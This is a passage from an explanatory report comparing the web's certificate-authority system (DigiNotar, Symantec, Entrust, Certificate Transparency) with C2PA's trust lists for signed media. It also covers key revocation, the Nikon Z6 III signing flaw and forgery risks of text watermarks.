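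These reports give browser makers a record from which to judge a CA and let other CAs check for the same fault, so a large number of them need not mean that the system is getting worse. But a CA will report honestly only if it expects better treatment for doing so, which is why the contrast between Comodo and DigiNotar matters. Some commenters on Mozilla's decision wanted Comodo removed too, and others replied that this would teach CAs to hide their mistakes.

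### Certificate Transparency

A CA can't report a certificate it doesn't know it issued. Certificate Transparency deals with this by making certificates public, whether or not the CA has noticed anything wrong.

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a nearly finished version to several public logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed receipt with a time on it, promising to add the entry soon, typically within a day.
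3. The CA puts the receipts into the finished certificate, and browsers reject certificates that have too few. Apple requires at least two for certificates valid for less than 15 months, according to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024).
4. Site owners, or services they hire, run monitors. These programs read new entries and raise an alert when one names a domain they are watching.

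The logs are append-only, so operators can add entries but can't remove or change them without detection. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, which the operator signs. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. To prove that a certificate is in a log, the operator supplies only the hashes along the path from that entry to the final hash, about 30 for a log with a billion entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so monitors need to compare the signed hashes they receive.

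Certificate Transparency exposes a false certificate but does not prevent a CA from issuing it. The log operator doesn't check whether the owner of google.com requested the certificate, so a false one with valid receipts will work in every browser until someone notices it and browsers block it. An intruder like DigiNotar's would have to either log the certificate, where Google could see it, or leave it out and have browsers reject it. In 2011 Google had to wait for a user in Iran to see a warning. With logs, it could have learned of the certificate within about a day, before the mass interception started. A small newspaper that runs no monitor would get much less protection.

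A case from October 2026 shows why it helps for browsers to enforce logging. A researcher called Wayne found that eMudhra, an Indian CA, had generated eight of its signing keys with almost no randomness, so anyone could work them out from public certificates. Wayne proved it by signing a message with each key. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that the keys had been exposed since April 2025, but that the logs contained no certificates issued with them in that time. Nobody could therefore have used the keys to deceive a browser that requires log receipts, as Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari do.

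Much other software, such as command-line tools, doesn't require receipts, so the empty logs don't rule out an attack on it with an unlogged certificate. Many of these programs also don't check for revocation, and will accept the weak keys until someone updates the software.

### Removing an authority in stages

Browser makers had no safe alternative to distrusting all of DigiNotar's certificates at once, because they could not tell the false ones from the genuine ones. But suddenly removing trust breaks legitimate websites. Google argued in 2017 that it also shows users so many errors that they learn to ignore security warnings.

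Google first planned to shorten the maximum lifetime Chrome would accept for Symantec certificates, release by release, from 33 months to nine. Web developers complained that they could not tell when their own sites would stop working. The final plan was based on issue dates, which site owners could look up. Entrust's removal was simpler. Chrome would reject certificates issued after a single cut-off date, and existing ones would keep working until they expired.

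A browser that rejects certificates issued after a cut-off date needs a reliable issue date. The CA writes this date in the certificate, so a dishonest CA can backdate it. Mozilla relied on the CA's date, while Chrome used the dates on the log receipts, which the CA can't change without a log operator's help. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, considered the security value of Mozilla's method virtually nonexistent. Ayer wrote that its purpose was to retire a CA that posed no immediate danger. Since no certificate could last longer than 398 days, Mozilla could eventually remove Entrust from its list of trusted CAs without breaking any site. But Ayer thought Mozilla would have achieved this much better by rejecting certificates that expired after a set date, regardless of their stated issue date.

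Ayer also found that many programs outside browsers could not apply the cut-off, because they use copies of Mozilla's root store in a file format that cannot record conditions. Some maintainers of these copies kept Entrust, which meant the programs would continue to accept new certificates. Others removed it, which meant the programs would reject old certificates that Mozilla intended to keep valid.

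### Shorter lifetimes

A bad certificate is a risk to browsers only until it expires. In 2017 the CA/Browser Forum cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 39 months to 825 days, and the limit later fell to 398 days. A 2025 ballot scheduled further reductions. According to DigiCert, the maximum fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029.

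If someone steals a website's key at a random point in the certificate's life, the certificate has on average 199 days left under a 398-day limit, but about 24 under a 47-day limit. This matters most for software that never checks for revocation. The ballot also reduces how long a CA may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain, from 398 days to eventually ten (Clint Wilson, 2025, *Voting Period Begins*), so a certificate can't stay in use for long after a domain changes hands.

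Short lifetimes do little against someone who controls a CA's own key, because that person can keep issuing new certificates. They would not have stopped the attack in Iran either. A 47-day certificate issued on 10 July 2011 would have expired on 26 August, after 22 days of mass interception.

*Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) reports that 25 of the 30 participating CAs voted in favour and none voted against. The Taiwanese CA TWCA abstained because it thought the step from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's worry that sites unable to automate renewal might give up encrypted connections. This is a real problem for small organisations with old equipment. But automation also lets a site change its CA quickly when one fails, and Entrust's customers showed how slow replacement can be without it.

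### Who pays the authorities, and who punishes them

CAs earn their money from the websites they certify. The people whom a false certificate would deceive pay CAs nothing and have no contract with them. A CA that enforces the rules strictly therefore loses goodwill among its customers, while most of the benefit goes to others. In an incident before 2024, Entrust listed eight customers who were resisting immediate revocation, for reasons including end-of-year freezes on system changes.

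Customers have little reason to reward a stricter CA. A bank that pays extra for the most careful CA is still exposed to the least careful one in the root store. Higher prices don't solve the problem. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz noted in 2011 that DigiNotar had charged about a thousand euros for a certificate. Without the threat of removal, competition would favour whichever CA gave its customers the least trouble.

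That threat is weaker against a large CA. According to Google, Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of the certificate checks that Firefox made in early 2017, although busy websites inflated the figure. Removing Symantec overnight would have blocked a large part of the web. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* reported that well over 1% of the million most popular sites still had certificates that Firefox was about to reject, even after more than a year's notice and an offer of free replacements from DigiCert. Mozilla postponed the change and accepted the extra risk to its users.

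Browsers did stop trusting Symantec, so calling a large certificate authority "too big to distrust" overstates the case. But Chrome took 19 months from the first proposal to the last step. If an attacker had held Symantec's keys, browser makers would have had to either break a great many websites or leave the attacker far more time than the DigiNotar attacker had. Shorter certificate lifetimes should help, because by 2029 every site will have to replace its certificate at least every 47 days anyway.

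The power to remove an authority also belongs to very few organisations. After Mozilla removed DigiNotar, a commenter, Ken Dawber, objected that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner" and that DigiNotar's innocent customers were suffering for it. Dawber wanted an outside body to decide while another CA ran DigiNotar's business. Veditz replied that nobody has a right to a place in Mozilla's root store and that users who disagree can choose another browser. Veditz added that a new manager could not recall the false certificates already in circulation.

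Users can change browsers, but websites can't choose which browsers their visitors use, so a certificate authority (CA) that Chrome rejects can sell few certificates. Google is itself a CA. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a forum thread sahsanu started about the Symantec plan, someone asked whether Google was clearing the way for its own certificate business. The poster offered no evidence, and Symantec's record was bad enough to explain the decision. Still, people will always question the motives of a company that judges its competitors.

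Dawber's outside judge would have its own problems. In 2011 the obvious candidate was the Dutch government, which was a DigiNotar customer and got its first assessment of the company wrong. An appeal that took months would have been useless to people in Iran, though it would have done little harm in Entrust's case, where nobody was in immediate danger. The web's procedures have never distinguished between urgent cases and those that can wait.

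The main checks on browser makers are publicity and their dependence on each other. Mozilla discusses removals of certificate authorities (CAs) in public, and Google did the same for Symantec. In 2017 Google noted that Apple and Microsoft did not announce their removals in advance. Google also pointed out that users tend to blame the browser when it is the only one that rejects a CA, which gives each company a reason to persuade the others first.

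These checks don't always slow a large browser maker. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting CA keys of a widely used type, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027. Websites with certificates that depend on such a key have just over three months to replace those certificates, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning.

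## How C2PA decides whose signatures count

C2PA runs its own root programme for signed media. The programme sets conditions for both the products that sign and the authorities that certify them.

### Valid, trusted and true

*Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, calls a manifest valid if its signature passes verification, and trusted if the certificate also traces back to an accepted trust anchor. An impostor who signs a picture with a home-made certificate in OpenAI's name therefore produces a valid but untrusted manifest. The specification requires software to show a warning beside data from an invalid manifest. Its display rule does not mention valid manifests from untrusted signers, so an app could show OpenAI's name with little to indicate that nobody has checked the name.

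Even a trusted manifest can contain false statements. If a camera's clock is a year behind, the camera signs the wrong date and the signature passes every check.

The signer is normally a product. C2PA's *FAQs* explain that the core standard protects privacy by not attributing content to people or organisations. A trusted signature on the picture of the flooded street therefore shows that developer A's generator signed it, but not who typed the prompt.

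### How a product gets a trusted certificate

C2PA opened its Conformance Program in June 2025. The programme covers certificate authorities, validator products, which check manifests, and generator products, which write and sign them. In this sense a camera is a generator product, just as an AI image generator is. The maker of one goes through these steps:

1. The maker sends C2PA an expression of interest and signs a legal agreement. It does not have to become a member.
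2. It describes the product's security in writing. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the description covers how the product generates and stores keys, which other systems it relies on and how it guards against misconfiguration and abuse.
3. C2PA assesses this evidence, adds the product to a public list and issues a conformance letter.
4. The maker sends the letter and a public key to an approved CA. SSL.com, one of these CAs, says in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that it also verifies the organisation's identity.
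5. The CA issues the certificate. It may first ask a phone or camera for fresh evidence, backed by the device's security hardware, that the device is in the approved state.
6. When someone opens a signed file, the checking software follows the chain of certificates to C2PA's trust list.

C2PA's Certificate Policy serves the same purpose as the Baseline Requirements on the web. It sets rules for CAs that issue C2PA certificates and for products that use them. Since July 2025, these certificates have also carried a purpose code specific to C2PA. Earlier versions of the standard relied on certificates meant for email or document signing, which alone no longer chain to the official list.

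Anyone can search the lists of authorities and products in C2PA's online Conformance Explorer. DigiCert's *Issue C2PA claim signing certificates* confirms that DigiCert is one of the authorities and that it will not certify a device until C2PA has listed the device. *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*, a guide by the software company SoftwareSeni, described the programme as still in early enrolment.

### Assurance levels and self-assertion

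Each certificate records an assurance level, which indicates how confident a reader can be that the product is secure and signs only what its makers intended. Even a high level doesn't guarantee that the product's pictures are genuine. There are two levels so far. C2PA sets a maximum for each product, but a particular copy can receive a lower one. For example, an app that qualifies for level 2 on phones with secure hardware might get only level 1 on an older phone.

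At launch, C2PA relied on applicants to vouch for their own compliance. Scott Perry, a consultant who helped design the programme, said in May 2025 that C2PA did not yet have "the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of Perry's talk, explains that auditing was complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. That November, Perry and Scouten's *C2PA & CAWG* (2025) listed independent assessment and two further levels for the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark beside the date.

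Self-assertion provides some assurance because the maker has to document its design, answer C2PA's questions and sign a contract, and it could lose its place on the list if it lies. But a review of the maker's own documents won't reveal a flaw the maker has missed, like the one that surfaced in Nikon's Z6 III camera in September 2025.

Content Credentials can be faked without breaking current cryptographic standards, although C2PA's FAQs claim otherwise. Perry and Scouten list the threats that C2PA's own risk assessment identified, which include stealing a signing key, misusing a product that signs, and posing as an approved product when a CA issues certificates automatically.

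### The frozen interim list

Before the programme existed, C2PA's public Verify website used an interim list of known certificates. C2PA stopped accepting new entries on 1 January 2026, but certificates already on the list will work until they expire. A picture signed with one of them while the certificate was current remains valid under what C2PA calls the legacy trust model.

Checking software may use both lists if it tells users which one a signature relies on, or it may ignore the interim list. One app can therefore show an older photograph as trusted while another shows the same photograph as signed by an unknown signer.

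According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, C2PA's public Verify website was still using the interim list in February 2026, after the freeze. It could therefore have failed to recognise a newly approved product's certificate from the official list.

### Who runs the programme

C2PA's 11-member Steering Committee governs the programme, and a Conformance Task Force administers it. C2PA has more than 300 members, but few sit on the committee. Under the charter, which the Linux Foundation publishes, general members can join working groups but have no committee seat. Contributors, the lowest tier, also have no seat and cannot take part in decisions that need a supermajority.

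Some companies on the committee make the products that the programme assesses. Google has a seat, and one of its employees co-chairs the task force. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher assurance level. There is no sign that the phone had an easier review, but competitors have reason to ask whether it did. On the web, the CA/Browser Forum can change its rules only with support from both the companies that issue certificates and those that check them. C2PA's charter instead divides members by tier, and companies such as Google both issue certificates and check them.

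The legal agreements provide for mediation and dispute resolution between C2PA and the companies that sign them. A photographer whose camera maker loses its place on the list is not a party to any of these agreements. DigiNotar's customers were in a similar position when browsers stopped trusting its certificates.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, has worked inside C2PA. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, which presents its lessons from that work, calls for civil society to take part in setting standards and for oversight to continue after a standard is finished. C2PA gave WITNESS a role in assessing harms during the design stage, but decisions about who may sign came later, and the Steering Committee has final authority over them.

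### Krawetz's objection to a separate list

Neal Krawetz, who runs the photo-analysis site FotoForensics and writes the Hacker Factor blog, objected to the certificates that C2PA's early adopters used. In *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates* (Krawetz, 2024), he reported that FotoForensics had received more than 2,500 pictures with C2PA signatures, all with certificate chains outside the trust store that browsers and operating systems share.

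In September 2025, C2PA responded to common criticisms. It argued that provenance is a different problem from securing websites and needs its own list of authorities, so that only trusted organisations can issue credentials. This is a good reason for a separate list, because a web certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a domain, which doesn't show whether a camera protects its key. But C2PA itself says the list in use until shortly before that response was unofficial and maintained internally, so someone checking Krawetz's 2,500 pictures in 2024 had no official list to use.

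C2PA also defended its certificates by pointing out that web browsers have used the same kind for decades. But whether C2PA's certificates can serve the same purpose depends on conditions that media, unlike the web, mostly don't meet.

### Where the comparison with the web breaks down

A browser shows a warning when a website's certificate is missing or bad, and few businesses can risk customers seeing it. A picture without a manifest opens normally. C2PA doesn't intend to change this, and wrote in its specification that the standard should not make content less accessible. If unsigned pictures triggered warnings, almost every picture would show one, and people would soon ignore them.

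Without that penalty, removal by C2PA is a much weaker threat than removal by Chrome. An image generator that C2PA removes keeps its users, and its pictures look the same as before. In Europe, the AI Act's interoperability test puts some pressure on developers to stay on the list, but none on people who mean to deceive.

Someone who wants to pass off an AI picture as a photograph often doesn't need a certificate, because they can just delete the manifest. The DigiNotar intruder, by contrast, had to break into a certificate authority because a fake Gmail server without an accepted certificate would have set off warnings. The trust list is useful against a forger who needs to add a claim, such as a camera signature on a fake.

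Even that forger may be able to use a legitimate product. A C2PA certificate names a product that any customer can use, whereas a web certificate names a site whose owner controls what appears there. If one customer in a million misuses a camera, C2PA can't remove that customer from its list, and removing the camera would punish everyone else who owns one.

Another difference is that C2PA signatures may need to be checked long after they are made. A browser checks a certificate during a connection that may last a few minutes, and a site that loses its certificate can install a new one the same day. A photograph may matter in a trial 20 years later, after the camera has been scrapped and the CA has closed. C2PA uses trusted time-stamps to handle ordinary certificate expiry.

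Time-stamps help less when nobody knows when an authority was broken into. C2PA would have to choose a date after which software stops trusting that authority's signatures. Moving the date later would spare more genuine photographs but leave more forgeries trusted. Suppose the authority's customers sign a million genuine pictures a month, and the break-in happened at some point in the last six months. The safest date would remove trusted status from six million genuine pictures. Websites could recover from a similar decision by replacing their certificates, but photographers can't retake their old pictures.

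The web also has several root programmes, while C2PA has one. Google and Mozilla each made their own decision about Entrust. C2PA's specification requires checking software to accept every authority on the official list for C2PA's certificates, so a software maker that drops one on its own no longer follows the standard. This prevents the confusion that Entrust's removal caused among programs with different copies of Mozilla's list. But if the Steering Committee is slow to remove a bad authority, no other programme can act first.

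Software makers can add authorities, and C2PA encourages them to offer lists from other organisations. IPTC runs one for news publishers, with members such as Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. IPTC does not accept any certificate that a software vendor uses to sign for several organisations, because listing it would mark all of them as verified publishers. C2PA's list covers only the tool, so a reader who wants to know which newsroom published a picture also needs IPTC's list.

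### Which of the web's remedies C2PA has

C2PA has adopted several of the protections that browser makers developed after earlier failures, but not the one that exposes false certificates.

| Protection on the web | In C2PA |
|---|---|
| Common rules for authorities | Yes, in the Certificate Policy |
| Removing an authority from a set date | Yes, each trust-list entry can have an end date |
| Revoking a single certificate | Yes, but attaching proof of its status to a file is only a recommendation |
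| Independent assessment | Planned for signing products, which began with self-assertion |
| Several root programmes that decide separately | No, one official list, to which software can add others |
| A public log of certificates that checking software enforces | No |

C2PA's end dates improve on the web's cut-offs in one respect, because they apply to the time-stamp on the signed file, which can come from a company other than the CA. Mozilla's cut-off for Entrust relied on a date that Entrust itself wrote in each certificate. The improvement disappears if the failed CA also issued the time-stamp, which could easily happen because DigiCert and SSL.com sell both certificates and time-stamps.

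C2PA has no equivalent of Certificate Transparency. The specification's standard results for checking software include expired, revoked and untrusted certificates, but none for a certificate that is missing from a public log. The list of approved products doesn't fill this gap, because it shows who may receive a certificate, not which certificates the authorities have issued.

If an approved CA issued a certificate in Google's name to someone else, Google would have no log to check and would probably learn of the mistake only when a suspicious picture turned up. When eMudhra's weak keys became known in 2026, the web's logs showed that no one had used them to deceive the main browsers. In a similar case involving C2PA certificates, investigators would depend on the CA's own records, which an intruder might have altered.

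In the meantime, C2PA can check how some certificate authorities (CAs) have handled past mistakes on the web. Companies such as DigiCert issue certificates for both the web and C2PA, and the policy of the CCADB, a database that browser makers share, requires web CAs to disclose their audits and incidents. C2PA would have no such record for a new company that certifies only cameras.

A log for media would need different rules from the web's. Web certificates name public sites, and few people object to a log listing them. A phone may have its own certificate, and a public entry for it could help someone link separate photographs to that phone. C2PA could avoid this by logging the certificates of companies' servers and of certificate authorities, but not those of individual devices. The log would then cover AI developers that sign on their own servers, but it would not reveal false device certificates.

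### A small open-source developer

Suppose a volunteer writes a free photo editor. C2PA charges no licence fee, so the volunteer can implement the standard without asking permission. The editor will produce valid manifests, but other people's software won't treat them as trusted until the volunteer completes the conformance programme and gets a certificate.

In *Due Diligence Actions*, C2PA recognises that the cost of a compliant certificate may exclude some people. SSL.com has removed part of that cost. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, Leo Grove, who runs the company, announced level 1 certificates that are free for a year and include up to 10,000 time-stamps. That is about 27 time-stamped pictures a day, enough for testing or a small group of users. Grove expects larger customers to buy the premium tier, so the offer is also a way to win business.

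Even with a free certificate, the volunteer still has to write a security description, sign a legal agreement and pass SSL.com's check on the organisation, which may be awkward if the project is only a group of people on the internet. The project also needs somewhere to keep the signing key. If the key is in the published code, anyone can copy it and sign anything. If it is on a server, the project has to pay for the server and stop altered copies of the editor from using it. C2PA has approved one particular product, but open-source software is meant to let people change it.

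The specification allows software to let users keep an "address book" of signers they trust who are not on the trust list. Users have to add the entries themselves, because the software maker is not allowed to add any in advance. A newspaper could add the volunteer's certificate and accept pictures from staff who use the editor. Readers who have never heard of the project would still see an untrusted signature.

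### An anonymous witness

A phone that signs its recordings could help identify someone who films police violence. C2PA's main answer to fears about surveillance is that the phone's certificate identifies the product, not its owner. But the manifest may include the time and place of the recording, and if the phone uses the same certificate for many files, anyone who links one file to the owner can link the rest. C2PA lets people redact some details later, but only if they know the details are there.

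A separate extension, designed by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) for people and organisations that want credit for their work, can attach a name. In July 2026, WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examined how such systems could expose the people who use them. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes a scenario from it in which a filmmaker's distributors require C2PA software. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the advanced settings panel where she could turn this off.

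This scenario could occur without a flaw in the cryptography or a breach of the core standard. C2PA strongly encourages software makers to give creators control over what a manifest includes, and the identity extension is optional, but the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that products could override such guidance. C2PA is also poorly placed to prevent the problem, because it takes responsibility for what a product records about its own actions and leaves claims about people to other groups, including CAWG. A product could therefore have an excellent security rating and still reveal its user's name by default.

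CAWG has discussed a technical remedy. Perry and Scouten describe "identity hooks", in which the software would create a new pair of keys for every file and keep a private record of which pair belongs to which file. The filmmaker could later prove that she made one film without revealing that she also made another. This was still a proposal in November 2025.

*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a press photographer who wants to show that a picture comes from a news agency without revealing their own identity, because they fear retaliation from a hostile government. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a court could then force it to do so.

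Blind signatures are designed for this kind of problem. The photographer creates a new key and disguises it with a random number before sending it to the agency. The agency checks that the request comes from a staff member and signs the disguised key. The photographer then removes the disguise, which leaves an ordinary agency signature on a key the agency has never seen. But if a staff member uses such a key to sign fakes, the agency can't find out who did it.

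The witness could avoid these risks by removing the manifest before posting the video, but platforms might then distrust or hide the video because it is unsigned. WITNESS (2021), which was then co-chairing C2PA's task force on threats and harms, urged people to resist any move to make provenance an obligation "in order to be trusted or visible" on platforms. C2PA says its system is opt-in, but platforms and governments decide how to treat unsigned media, and C2PA can't promise that they will treat it fairly. Penalising unsigned media would bring C2PA closer to the web's system and give the trust list more force, but it would also hurt people who leave out a signature for their own safety.

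### A state-controlled authority

C2PA says any organisation that runs a CA and meets the Certificate Policy can be on the trust list. A government's CA could meet the technical requirements as well as a private company's. Once on the list, it could issue a certificate in the name of a foreign camera maker and use it to sign staged footage. Validation software around the world would accept the signature, and the camera maker would have no public log to check for such certificates.

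A state CA could also learn roughly when and where people were recording signed video by logging the IP addresses of phones that contact it. The specification recommends that signing software check with the CA that its certificate is still valid before signing. When browsers made similar checks in 2011, DigiNotar's server recorded their IP addresses. Phones could reveal less by reusing a recent result, but they would still have to contact the CA occasionally.

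A government could also do harm by refusing certificates. Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*, a law firm's account of the WITNESS report, mentions someone who loses the chance to verify content because the government considers them ideologically unsuitable. An independent newsroom that builds its own camera app could face the same treatment if the law allowed only the state's CA to certify it.

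C2PA could reject every state-controlled CA, but a committee that includes Google, Meta and OpenAI would then decide which governments to trust. The specification allows phones to accept CAs that aren't on the official list, so a government that C2PA rejected could require phones sold in its country to accept its CA. Only those phones would trust the CA's false certificates, but the same video could then appear trusted in that country and untrusted everywhere else.

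Admitting such a CA with limits would be safer. C2PA could accept the CA's certificates only for products made in the CA's own country, an idea similar to F-PKI's proposal for web addresses. Entries in C2PA's trust list identify a CA and the dates between which software should trust it, but they have no field for limiting which makers the CA may certify.

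## Keeping keys safe, and what happens when one fails

A signature can be worthless even when the certificate authority (CA) is careful, because someone may have stolen the signing key or the product may have signed something it shouldn't have. Watermarks also depend on secret keys, but a provider that loses control of one has fewer ways to recover.

### Storing signing keys

Companies that sign on their own servers often keep the key in a hardware security module. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting and using a signing certificate* describes this as a physical device that manages keys and performs operations with them. The server sends the module a hash and gets back a signature, so an intruder who copies the server's files doesn't get the key. However, one who controls the server can make the module sign forgeries until the company notices.

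Cameras and phones need similar protection in a chip, because a thief can take the device apart. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, C2PA's higher assurance level requires hardware-backed controls. The Phoblographer describes a dedicated chip in Leica's cameras. Nikon's system loaded a certificate onto a camera when its owner requested one online.

Developers also have to replace any test keys before they release a product. C2PA's open-source tools come with test certificates and private keys for use during development. Anyone can download these keys, so a product that still used one after release would not have a secret signing key.

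A maker can put the same key in every camera of a model or give each camera its own. If 500,000 cameras share a key, a thief who extracts it from one camera can sign as any of them, and revoking the certificate affects all 500,000 owners. If each camera has its own key, revocation affects one owner. But separate keys create a privacy risk for people like the anonymous witness. Using a new key for every picture would avoid that risk, but the CA would have to issue far more certificates. Separate keys also don't help if every camera has the same design flaw.

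### How a signature outlives its certificate

Trusted time-stamps come from a time-stamping authority (TSA). The signing software sends the TSA a hash, and the TSA returns a signed statement of the time. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for TSAs.

Software that checks a signed picture in 2040 must compare the certificate's dates with the time in the TSA's statement, not the date in 2040. If the certificate was current at the stated time, its later expiry doesn't matter. Without a trusted time-stamp, the signature stops being valid under C2PA's rules when the certificate expires.

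A camera without an internet connection can't contact a TSA. C2PA lets other software add a time-stamp later, but this proves only that the picture existed by the later time. The signature on a picture taken on 1 March fails validation if the signing certificate expires on 10 March and the time-stamp dates from 20 March.

The keys of time-stamping authorities (TSAs) are another target for thieves. Version 2.2 of the C2PA specification does not require software to check whether a TSA's certificate has been revoked. A forger with a stolen TSA key and a stolen signing key could give a fake any date on which both certificates were current, including one before the thefts.

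### Stolen in January, discovered in June

Suppose a thief copies a camera maker's signing key on 10 January, and the maker finds out on 10 June. The certificate authority revokes the certificate and must choose the date from which the revocation applies. According to C2PA, revocation can apply to some signatures and not others, depending on their time-stamps.

Time-stamps can't distinguish files signed by a thief using a stolen key from files signed by the maker. A time-stamping authority (TSA) receives only a hash and will stamp one for anybody, so a forgery from March can have a time-stamp as valid as that of a genuine photograph from March.

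| File | Revoked from 10 January | Revoked from 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, time-stamped in December | Accepted | Accepted |
| Genuine, time-stamped in March | Rejected | Accepted |
| Forged, time-stamped in March | Rejected | Accepted |
| Genuine, no time-stamp | Rejected | Rejected |

The table applies only if the checking software detects the revocation. The software can query the CA online, but C2PA makes this optional because the query can reveal which file someone is checking. C2PA therefore recommends that signing software query the CA just before signing and attach the response to the manifest.

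That attached answer defeats a backdated revocation. In March the CA still believed the certificate was good, so it would have given the thief that answer. Under version 2.2, an attached answer of "good", together with a valid time-stamp, establishes that the certificate was not revoked at the time of signing. The forgery therefore passes even if the CA later dates the revocation to January. The Content Authenticity Initiative presents it as an advantage that checking software doesn't need to query online services. Relying on the attached answer works well when a certificate expires, but not when a theft goes unnoticed for five months.

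The rules for online checks have the opposite problem. Read literally, they accept a time-stamped file only if its time-stamp falls within the period the CA's answer covers, typically a few days around the check. A genuine picture time-stamped in December, with no CA answer attached, would then fail a check in June, whichever date the CA chose. C2PA probably didn't intend this, because its security guidance says people can validate manifests indefinitely.

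The better date depends on what the key signs. Suppose the maker's cameras sign 100,000 pictures a day and the thief makes 50 fakes. Over the 151 days, the cameras sign 15.1 million genuine pictures, so a randomly chosen picture has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of being fake. But people mostly check disputed pictures, and the fakes are much more likely than genuine pictures to be disputed. The January date is therefore safer for a camera key, even though it is hard on honest photographers. The case for June is stronger for an AI developer's key. A forger could use that key to make genuine photographs look AI-made, but the January date would remove a trusted AI mark from millions of AI-made pictures.

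An AI developer may be able to avoid the choice by logging the hash of every file its servers sign. After a theft, it could re-sign the files in the log with a new key and disown the rest. This fails if the thief used the developer's own servers, because the log would then contain the forgeries too. Cameras usually sign without contacting their maker, so the maker would have no such log and photographers would have to rely on other evidence, such as their original raw files.

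Replacing keys frequently also limits the damage. DigiCert lets customers choose how long their C2PA certificates last. With a new key and certificate every 30 days, the thief's copy of the key would stop being useful by 9 February at the latest, and at most 3 million genuine pictures would be in doubt. Renewing the certificate for the same key would not help, because the thief would still have that key.

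### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon had to revoke certificates in 2025 even though nobody had reported a stolen key. On 27 August it released new firmware for the Z6 III, its first camera to support the Nikon Authenticity Service. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need people to trust their work.

Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera would sign a picture containing image data from a camera without C2PA. Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned a Z6 III, had discovered the flaw. The signing feature was in beta, but its signatures passed authentication checks. Nikon suspended the service the next day (PetaPixel, *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*, 2025).

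Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed image was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen. A more secure chip for the key would not have prevented this, because the camera itself applied the signature and the flaw was in how it determined what to sign.

About two weeks after the suspension, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the email, in which Nikon told photographers that the credentials on their images "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest users lost their proof too, and a different revocation date would not have saved it, because the flaw had existed since the first day.

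Cameras that already had certificates could still sign images after the suspension. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner synchronised it with Nikon's cloud service, so someone who wanted to keep making fakes could leave the camera offline.

Revocation should have made those fakes fail, but the available checking tools did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack turned the check on, the fake images failed. heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted them. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used open-source checker, to turn the check on by default.

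Nikon had still not restored the service by 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). It appears not to have done so by early December either, so photographers who bought the camera for its signatures have had a working service for nine days.

Other camera makers have added checks on what their cameras sign. To address photographs of fake images, Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* offers a test of whether the camera captured a real, three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, the service covers still images but not video.

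### Why a watermark detector's key can forge

Unlike digital signatures, most text watermarks use the same secret key for marking and checking. SynthID-Text's detector computes the same token scores that guided the choice of words, so anyone with its key can also use those scores to choose words.

Someone with the key could put the provider's mark on a politician's genuine statement without changing many words, then present the mark as evidence that AI wrote the statement. In the earlier example with a one-round tournament, a marked passage of 400 tokens has on average only 30 more high-scoring tokens than an unmarked one.

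A provider that shares its key so that others can detect its mark also lets them forge it. If it gives the key to ten platforms, eleven organisations can forge the mark, and a thief needs to break into only one of them. The provider can instead keep the key and check content for others on request. Some newer schemes aim to let the public detect a mark without being able to forge it.

A provider can't revoke a leaked watermark key the way a certificate authority revokes a certificate. A text watermark contains no trusted date, so the detector can't accept marks from before the leak and reject later ones. The provider must either keep using the key for detection and report forgeries as genuine marks, or stop using it and lose the ability to recognise any text it marked with that key.

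### Old keys and closed companies

Providers can limit the damage from a leak by changing keys regularly. If a provider uses a new key each month, a thief with the March key can forge only text that appears to date from March. A forged article that mentions an event in July would be easy to expose.

The provider has to keep the old keys, because text from March will stay in circulation. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) notes that detection may also depend on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, and on other parts of the original system. A provider that replaces its model therefore has to keep whatever the old detector needs.

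Each additional key also gives unmarked text another chance to match by accident. Suppose a provider changes its key monthly for ten years and tests every passage against all 120 keys. If each test has a false-positive rate of 1% and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them wrongly reports a mark is:

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

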